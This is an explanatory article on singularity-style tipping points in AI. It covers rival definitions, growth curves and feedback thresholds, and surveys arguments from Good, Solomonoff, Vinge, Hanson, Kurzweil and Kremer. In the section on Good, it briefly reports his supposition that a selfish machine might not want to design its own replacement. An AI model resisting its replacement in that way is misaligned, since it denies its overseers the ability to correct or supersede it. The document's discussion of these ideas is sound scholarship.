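# Singularity-style tipping points in AI: what the idea means, and the arguments for and against it

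## What is meant by a singularity and by a tipping point

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) causes it by taking over research, including research on better machines, so that each advance helps produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" from 1983. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a process sustains itself through feedback, without an outside push. Many people who expect a singularity claim that AI research or the economy is approaching such a threshold.

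Writers use "singularity" to mean quite different things. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* compares rival definitions, the loosest of which covers any rapid disruption, such as digital photography's displacement of film. Five stronger meanings are relevant to tipping points, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

### Five meanings

A finite-time singularity is a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. On a graph, the curve gets steeper as it approaches a vertical line at that date, which it never crosses. The term describes a model, and using it doesn't require believing that the world will follow the model to infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field believes this. Modellers expect some limit left out of their equations to take effect before that date, much as physicists treat a singularity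 in a formula as a sign that the formula no longer applies.

Vinge's singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. In his 1983 essay, which Transpolitica quotes, he compared the arrival of minds greater than human to "the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole". His claim is about what people can know and doesn't specify a rate of growth. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had written about "singular points" in a similar sense in 1873. His examples included a rock balanced on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest on fire, where a cause too small to notice determines what happens next.

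In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He argues that the powers of technology grow exponentially, so the yearly gains eventually become enormous without any event having to trigger them.

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the "generation time". Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion, since Ord's use of the term includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work or where the gains quickly fizzle out.

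The economic tipping point is the threshold at which software directs, pays for and multiplies physical resources (labour, factories, energy) on the scale of an economy. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects an early stage of this, in which a "machine economy" with much capital and little labour grows inside the human one. The feedback runs through money, as in the models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), where AI raises economic output and the higher output finances more computing power and data, which improve the AI. Economists also speak of explosive growth, meaning that the world economy grows about ten times faster than today, commonly put at 30 per cent a year or more, whatever the cause.

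These meanings are less logically connected than the shared word suggests. A finite-time singularity implies accelerating growth, since a curve growing at a constant percentage rate can't reach infinity by a fixed date. But it doesn't imply an intelligence explosion. Ord recounts that in 1993 Michael Kremer modelled human population growth over the last million years and obtained a curve with a finite-time singularity, though the model didn't involve AI. Nor does a finite-time singularity make the future impossible to foresee, because the critical date can be calculated from the formula.

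Prediction can fail without any acceleration, as in Maxwell's example of the rock. One superhuman machine that never built a successor might be enough to make the future unpredictable in Vinge's sense. Steady exponential change doesn't imply any of the other four meanings. It has no threshold, and while it lasts it is about the easiest kind of growth to forecast.

An intelligence explosion would probably make the future hard to foresee, at least in detail, but it might not spread to the physical economy. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concede in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that even broadly superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Machines of fixed ability could also bring the economy to its threshold without an explosion in AI research, provided that they could build, run and pay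 for more machines.

### The shapes of growth

Most of these arguments draw on three types of growth. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate increases with size, fast enough that the curve has a finite-time singularity, meaning it goes to infinity at a finite time. Logistic growth, or an S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

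All three curves in the table start at 1. The exponential, e^(0.1t), grows at 10 per cent per unit of time throughout. The hyperbola, 1/(1 − 0.1t), has a growth rate of 10 per cent multiplied by its current value, so it grows at 10 per cent at the start, 20 per cent when it reaches 2, and 100 per cent when it reaches 10. The logistic curve, 10/(1 + 9e^(−0.1t)), has a ceiling of 10, and its growth rate falls from 9 per cent towards zero as it approaches that ceiling.

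| Time t | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 1.98 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.15 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value | 2.32 |
| 20 | 7.39 | – | 4.51 |
| 50 | 148 | – | 9.43 |

At t = 2 the three values lie within about 5 per cent of one another, too close for a noisy measurement to tell apart. By t = 9 the hyperbola is four times as high as the exponential, because each of its doublings takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and the endless series adds up to exactly 10. The exponential takes about 6.9 units for every doubling. After t = 10 the hyperbola's formula gives negative values (minus 10 at t = 11), a clear sign that the model no longer describes anything.

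The exponential and logistic curves diverge later and more gradually. At t = 9 they differ by about 13 per cent; at t = 50 the exponential has reached 148, while the logistic curve is still approaching 10. An observer at t = 5 who has only the data so far, and no theory of what sets the ceiling, has little basis for choosing between them.

Growth can also accelerate without being hyperbolic. Ord points to a neglected family of curves, including the double exponential, whose percentage growth rate rises without limit. These curves eventually overtake any exponential, but they never reach a singularity because their value is finite at every date.

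### Feedback and the number one

An epidemic is a simple example of a tipping point. Suppose that 100 people have an infection and each passes it on to 0.9 others on average. The next round brings 90 new cases, the one after that 81, and the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 cases in all, unless travellers keep bringing the infection in. If each person instead passes it on to 1.1 others, the next three rounds bring 110, 121 and 133 new cases, and the twenty-fifth brings more than 1,000. A slight change in behaviour, perhaps a little more crowding indoors, may be enough to raise the figure from 0.9 to 1.1, and the outbreak can then keep growing without new infections from outside.

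Economists who model AI research look for a similar threshold and measure feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If 1 per cent more researchers produce 0.5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

In the basic AI model of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency grows as AI systems need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. This efficiency affects its own rate of improvement by two routes. First, past discoveries directly change how hard the next ones are to find. Second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems contribute more to the search for better algorithms. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total strength of the feedback is the sum of the two.

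As an invented example, suppose the direct route has an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.5 per cent. The route through capability then has an elasticity of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total is 0.9. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.75 per cent, the route through capability rises to 0.6 and the total rises above one, to 1.1.

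In an epidemic, a value of one separates growth from decline, whereas in the model technology improves whether the total is above or below one. Below one, the percentage rate of improvement falls as technology advances. At exactly one, growth is exponential. Above one, the rate keeps rising even with outside inputs such as human labour and computing power held fixed, which is what "self-sustaining acceleration" means. (An epidemic past its own tipping point has an elasticity of exactly one in this sense, because twice as many infected people cause twice as many new infections, so its growth is only exponential.) AI can therefore speed up AI research visibly and profitably while the feedback remains below the threshold.

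Crossing the line need not be permanent either. Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities can change, and that bottlenecks (inputs or tasks that cannot be sped up and so limit the whole process) may weaken the loop after it has begun to accelerate. Growth would then speed up only for a while.

### Rival definitions of an intelligence explosion

Two papers published in September 2026 defined "intelligence explosion" in incompatible ways. Cunningham and colleagues used it only for the case where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and 21 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, used it for a dramatic acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defined it in a third way, as a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with computing power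 and human labour held fixed.

The definitions classify the same futures differently. If AI research ran ten times faster for two years and then returned to its old pace, twenty years of progress would arrive in two. Chan and colleagues would count this as an explosion. Tadepalli would not, because he excludes temporary rises in the growth rate, and neither would Cunningham and colleagues, because capabilities stay finite. Hyperbolic growth that would take a thousand years to become infinite meets both Tadepalli's definition and that of Cunningham and colleagues. Yet it would raise the level of technology by only about 11 per cent in its first century, too little for people living then to call it an explosion.

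Tadepalli grants that reaching infinity in finite time would be another reasonable definition, and shows that the two conditions coincide in the paper's model. They do not always coincide. Ord's double exponential, for example, does not reach infinity in finite time, even though its growth rate rises forever.

The looser sense is more useful for the general debate, because societies would have to cope with the speed of change, while the infinity is an artefact of the equations that hardly anyone expects to occur. In this sense, an intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration caused by AI doing AI research, and it need not involve infinite growth. "Finite-time singularity" can still be used for the curve. Cunningham and colleagues found that "recursive self-improvement" is also used inconsistently, for anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement to one that has fully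 automated it, so they based their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration instead. Ord's inclusive sense is fine as long as nobody takes the existence of a self-improvement loop as proof of an explosion.

### How the heads of AI companies use the word

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. The event horizon is the edge of a black hole, so the image is close to Vinge's. The essay's content differs from Vinge's idea because Altman still predicted what would happen and when. He forecast AI systems capable of new scientific insights by 2026 and commonplace robots doing physical tasks by 2027.

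Altman went further in July 2026, when he said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity," as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). ABC explained the word as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, but that definition is ABC's own. According to The Indian Express, Altman said in the same interview that AI is advancing along an exponential curve, with no single moment that anyone could pick out as the tipping point. He was describing steadily accelerating change, which is Kurzweil's sense of the word, and in effect denying that there was a threshold to cross.

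IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made a similar declaration in January 2026, but it does not quote him, so his meaning is unclear. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more reserved in May 2026, when he placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity and suggested that AI could have a hundred times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. He was describing the size of a change that is still mostly ahead. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports Hassabis's remarks and adds that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation.

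Clark has been the most explicit about his meaning. "The singularity is here," he told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, in a lecture printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He meant that AI is speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and he quoted Vinge in support. His meaning combines accelerating change with people becoming less able to foresee the future. He cannot have meant an intelligence explosion in the sense of Chan and colleagues, because he is one of that group of 22, which had written a month earlier that the productivity gains from automating AI research were still below the threshold for one.

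Clark's economic claims were also milder than the word "singularity" suggests. In the same lecture he described an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* puts the current figure at $30.77 trillion. Reaching $44 trillion in four years would take growth of a little more than 9 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is less than a third of the rate that economists commonly call explosive.

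## How the argument arose, 1958 to 1993

The case for a singularity grew out of two ideas with separate histories. The first was that technology as a whole was changing so fast that human life would soon have to break with its past. The second was that a clever enough machine could build a cleverer one. Vinge combined them in a 1993 essay, and most later versions of the argument start from that essay or the sources he quoted in it.

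### Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam remembered it

The earliest use of "singularity" for technological change that Vinge knew of is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and helped design the first electronic computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

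That sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam was paraphrasing an undated conversation with von Neumann, and he did not make clear which of them chose the word "singularity". When Ulam (1957) sent a draft of the obituary to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, he said he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence also doesn't mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata, which Ulam describes elsewhere in the obituary without connecting it to the singularity.

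In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, so the phrase may suggest wild behaviour more than a climb to infinity. Both men would have known this, though they may have been speaking loosely.

In his own writing, von Neumann had a different worry. In *Can we survive technology*, a 1955 essay in Fortune, he argued that the industrial revolution had stayed safe by spreading over ever more territory, and that it ran out of room in the first half of the twentieth century. He saw this as a limit on safety, not on technological progress itself. His argument does not require a machine that improves itself, and is closer to the later view, which Kurzweil made famous, that history as a whole has been accelerating.

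### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, made his argument at least three times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) said that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly" occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result would be either utopia or human extermination.

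Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched how engineers might get that far. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms account for only about a million of those years. Good concluded that the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but giving it the potential of a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

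The best-known version, by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, replaces the story about lizards with a definition. Its argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine is therefore better than people at designing machines. If it was the best that people could design, it can design something better than itself.
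4. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to each of its successors.
5. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. They did not, but that mistake affects only the first step. The more serious problem is the move from step 4 to step 5, where he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

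Steps 1 to 4 establish that each machine is better than the last, but not how much better or how long the next one takes to design. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. The scores run 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, without ever reaching 120. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good's argument requires, but the gains shrink toward zero.

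Slow steps would have a similar effect. If each machine is 10 per cent better than its predecessor but takes twice as long to design, and the first takes one year, then five generations take 31 years and bring a total gain of 61 per cent. Even a steady gain of 10 per cent every six months is only exponential growth, at 21 per cent a year. An explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise sharply, so the gains have to stay large enough and the generation time has to shrink enough to make that happen.

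Under Good's definition, the machine *far* surpasses human designers, so it should presumably improve on their work quickly, and the first step could well be a big one. The size of later steps depends on how hard AI is to improve once the easier improvements are gone, which the definition doesn't address. Critics who expect diminishing returns disagree with Good on this point.

Good saw some possible obstacles. In the 1962 paper he conceded that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", so that machines could translate languages and write poetry quickly but without much inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organize, as can happen to large businesses and countries. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it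 improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. These were reasonable worries, and they fit poorly with the word "unquestionably", which he used in both papers.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, worked out a timetable for the intelligence explosion, which Good had not done. "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" (1985) describes an "infinity point", a date at which the growth of AI becomes infinite in Solomonoff's model.

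In a simplified version of the arithmetic, human researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. AI researchers of equal ability then take over, running on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling also takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of research in one year, and the two years' worth after that in six months.

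| Doubling | Researchers' speed at the time | Time it takes | Total time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 5th | 16 | 6.5 weeks | 3.875 years |
| 10th | 512 | 34 hours | 3.996 years |

The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. At the end of each doubling, the speed equals 4/(4 − t), where t is the number of years since the start, so the growth is hyperbolic. The date of the singularity depends on the details. If the researchers benefited from every small improvement immediately, instead of waiting for a full doubling, the speed would become infinite after about 2.9 years.

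The calculation assumes that AI researchers as good as human ones already exist. It also assumes that faster computers speed up every part of the work, including experiments and the manufacture of new chips, and that each doubling takes the same amount of thought. Finally, it assumes that computer speed has no physical limit. This is certainly false, although a limit far above today's speeds would leave room for many doublings.

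Changing one assumption can remove the infinity. If each new generation of computers takes three months to manufacture however fast the researchers think, the intervals between doublings become 2.25 years, 1.25 years, 9 months, 6 months and so on, approaching 3 months, and they no longer add up to a finite total. Speed would still end up growing sixteenfold every year. If instead each doubling required twice as much thought as the last, every one would take two years, the pace human researchers had set before the AI took over.

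In 1999 notes on Vinge's singularity, the roboticist Hans Moravec refined the calculation by treating knowledge and computing power as separate quantities that feed each other. His equations reached infinity in a finite time whether computing power rose exponentially with knowledge or only with the square of knowledge.

### Vinge's essays

Vinge, who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, put forward his idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 and developed it at length for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre in March 1993. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes both Ulam's recollection and Good's argument. In it, Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

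He saw four ways in which it might come about:

- People might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between computers and their users might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

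Good had considered breeding human geniuses, but only as a fallback if machines disappointed him. Vinge gave more weight to routes that kept humans involved, and thought that enhancing people would probably be easier than building a superhuman mind from scratch. Having several routes made him more confident that one would work. But the routes aren't independent, because by his own account the first three rely largely on better computer hardware.

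He based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of that hardware. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been saying the same for thirty years, so he committed himself to a range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, and as of October 2026 the wider range has about four years left.

Vinge argued for rapid change by comparison with evolution. Natural selection works slowly, through the survival and death of animals. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster by working through possibilities in their heads. He argued that machines able to do the same at far higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans had left other animals. He thought progress driven by such machines would probably include creating even more intelligent entities, in even less time.

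Vinge's claim that prediction would fail rested on the same comparison. He reported that writers of technical science fiction had once felt free to set stories millions of years ahead, but now found an "opaque wall" across the near future because they couldn't convincingly describe characters much cleverer than themselves. This is an analogy based on novelists' experience, and it is far from a proof. People who can't imagine a superior mind's thoughts might still be able to predict some of its effects.

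Vinge's most useful addition may be his distinction between "weakly superhuman" minds, which are human-level minds running very fast, and "strongly superhuman" ones, which think in ways that extra speed could never produce. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life. In the simplified version of Solomonoff's sum, the researchers become only weakly superhuman, because nothing in the sum improves how they think. Good's argument needs machines that become better thinkers at each step, though extra speed might help them do so.

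Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. At an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, most participants expected computer hardware to match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than people generally believed, in which case existing computers might be ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further improvements. He thought the result would probably look like a golden age, but that progress would end there.

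### Replies from Vinge's readers

Vinge's essay attracted a following, but discussions of it often lost focus. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to focus them by inviting 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week public debate followed on an email list that September.

The commentators objected most often to Vinge's claim that people could not understand superhuman minds, as goldfish cannot understand people. Vinge had expected most of the criticism to fall on the idea of human-level machines. Hanson argued that goldfish fail because they can't think in abstractions, and that any creature with human-level cognition should be able to grasp a more advanced mind at least in outline, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition was still that such minds would be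 unknowable, but for the purposes of debate he defended a milder claim, that progress in a world of superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He also said that nothing need become infinite, and that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggested otherwise.

The milder claim is much easier to accept, but it concedes a good deal, because people can still partly forecast a future they understand less well. Hal Finney, a software developer, made this point with an example about butterflies in an email exchange during the debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Butterflies know almost nothing about human beings, but they keep away from large animals, and they are right to avoid people because some would try to catch them.

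Hanson's other main objection was to Vinge's claim, as he understood it, that progress gets faster as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years although human brains had become no quicker, and that computers had become enormously faster over the previous century without much effect on the pace of progress. Finney replied that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference, and that the world's total computing power in 1998 was perhaps still too small to matter.

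Hanson was willing to suppose that computing power would matter eventually. If it came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, he estimated that the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Doubling every two years means growing by 41 per cent a year, which is well above the usual threshold for explosive growth. Although Hanson was a sceptic, his estimate implied that the economy would be transformed if the premise held, but without a singularity in the mathematical sense.

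The philosopher Max More addressed the gap in Good's argument more directly. He expected human-level AI eventually, but did not think superhuman intelligence would follow quickly or automatically. He pointed out that the world already contains plenty of human-level intelligence, yet human scientists had not built anything smarter. He also doubted that a superhuman mind would change everything within weeks, because it would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and institutions.

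In his reply, Vinge repeated that he expected the transition to be extremely fast but hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He spent more of the reply on a way his forecast could fail earlier, before machines reached the human level. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Vinge speculated that the most software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each thousandfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software could do. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce only steady progress in software, and projects to build very large systems would keep failing because of their complexity.

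Vinge said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers kept building large systems by deterministic engineering, and on the singularity if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. The neural networks behind current AI systems, which engineers train instead of programming rule by rule, look much more like the second possibility. Good had guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, so both men were more accurate about method than Good was about dates.

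Towards the end of the debate with Finney and colleagues, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes. He put a very abrupt transition first, arising from large numbers of small connected computers, and no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. This exasperated Hanson, who had organized the discussion assuming that Vinge had a specific theory to test. Hanson concluded that "singularity" meant little more than big changes once superhuman minds exist. Vinge's dramatic opinions about when those minds would arrive and how fast the changes would follow were not part of the concept, and Hanson complained that Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

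## The view that history has been accelerating towards a singularity

Hanson wanted a theory he could test, and he and several other writers have turned instead to long runs of historical data: a century of computer prices, a million years of population estimates, 12,000 years of economic output. They argue that change has been speeding up for about as long as anyone can measure it, so it is natural to expect it to speed up further. On this view, steady growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year for the rest of the century would be a break with the historical pattern.

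### Progress that feeds on its own products

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that every evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to make the next. Engineers design new chips on existing computers, for example. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it, which speeds up its improvement further. He thought most forecasters miss the acceleration because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they assume the recent pace will continue.

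He estimated that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade. By his count, the first 25 years of this century would bring as much progress as 100 years at the pace of 2000, and the whole century as much as about 20,000 years. His figures work if each decade is counted at the pace it reaches by its end. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times make 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. If the pace doubles smoothly instead, the totals are 67 years and about 14,800. The best evidence for the law comes from computing, because it has an agreed unit of measurement and overall progress does not.

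Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 in constant dollars would buy with each of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

These machines belonged to five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that progress in each one follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's Law, which covers only the fifth, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. A new technology had already replaced one whose progress was levelling off at least four times, and he expected this to continue.

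A chain of S-curves doesn't have to add up to an exponential, though. Suppose each technology improves performance tenfold before it stalls. If each lasts ten years, the chain grows exponentially. If the first lasts ten years and each later one lasts 10 per cent less time than its predecessor, infinitely many fit into 100 years and the chain has a finite-time singularity. If each lasts longer than its predecessor, growth slows. The argument therefore depends on how soon replacements arrive, and Kurzweil expected them to arrive on time mainly because earlier ones had.

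Some critics compare technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run short of food and space. He replied that technology draws on existing tools and human ingenuity, which inventors don't use up. Matter and energy do limit computation, but he calculated that growth wouldn't reach that limit this century.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the argument into equations. He let W stand for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to W. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, then

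dW/dt = cW

where c is a constant, and knowledge grows exponentially. The feedback has an elasticity of exactly one. To reproduce the upward bend in his data, Kurzweil multiplied the right-hand side by total spending on computers, which he assumed also grows exponentially. The result is a double exponential, which falls short of a finite-time singularity. The extra acceleration comes entirely from the assumption about spending, which the equation takes as given.

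Kurzweil knew that a small change to his equations would produce a true singularity. If knowledge, W, grew according to dW/dt = W², or with any other power above one, it would become infinite at a definite date. He rejected such equations because he found infinite knowledge "hard to imagine" when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because the trends so far matched a double exponential.

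According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, he has repeatedly claimed that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029. By 2045 he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, which he calls the singularity. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates. Since his curve never becomes vertical, 2045 is only the year when he judges the change large enough to call a singularity. Someone with a different standard could choose a different year on the same curve.

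Much of the case for such dates rests on hardware. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023, and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. He argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter. That follows if computing power doubles every year, as he assumed, since a hundredfold error would then move the date by less than seven years. A mistake about the doubling time would matter far more, because doubling every two years would double the whole wait. He also conceded that hardware wasn't enough, and expected researchers to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design.

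### More people, more ideas

Kurzweil's law describes acceleration in general terms. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) proposed a specific mechanism for it, based on two assumptions about people.

The first assumption is that any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it. A better plough takes the same work to invent whether a hundred farmers copy it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, which everyone can use. The second assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported a larger population instead of making people richer. The larger population then had more ideas, which improved technology again.

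In symbols, let A be the level of technology, p the population, and g each person's research productivity. The first assumption gives

growth rate of A = g × p

The second says how many people a given technology can feed. Land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less, and population settles where income per person is just enough to keep it stable. If land's share of output is 1 − α, then

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

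With a land share of one-third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Putting the two equations together gives

growth rate of p = [g / (1 − α)] × p

The growth rate is proportional to population, which makes growth hyperbolic. The number of people added each year rises with the square of population, so the elasticity of the feedback is two, well above the threshold of one.

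Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from 1,000,000 BC to 1990. In his simplest regression, annual growth rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people. The last column of the table applies that figure to some of his estimates.

| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until next estimate | Growth predicted from population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
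| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.0021% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

Growth in prehistory was two to five times faster than the formula implies. But the formula fits the broad pattern from the first row to 1960, a period in which population rose about 24,000-fold. If technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population, the two columns of growth rates would be unrelated.

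Random mistakes in the old estimates are unlikely to have created the pattern. If historians underestimate the population in some year, growth after that year looks too fast, so such errors make small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what Kremer found. He also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those with more land, and hence more people to begin with, later had faster technological change. This helps rule out the possibility that technology was speeding up by itself while population merely followed.

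If the fitted line is extended forward from 1960, population becomes infinite in about 2023. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had published a similar date, in 2026, apparently as a joke. Kremer didn't expect population to become infinite. In his fuller model, population eventually can't grow fast enough to keep up with technology, so incomes rise, and beyond a certain income people have fewer children. Population growth then falls without famine or environmental collapse. For plausible parameter values, technology settles into steady exponential growth.

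### Sudden changes of pace

The same history can also be seen as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modelled world output over two million years as three long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. For comparison, he added an earlier period in which the size of the largest animal brains increased.

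| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | about 152 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 246 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 144 times |

To estimate how fast a fourth economic mode might grow, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would be about as large as one of the past three. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of those speed-ups gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

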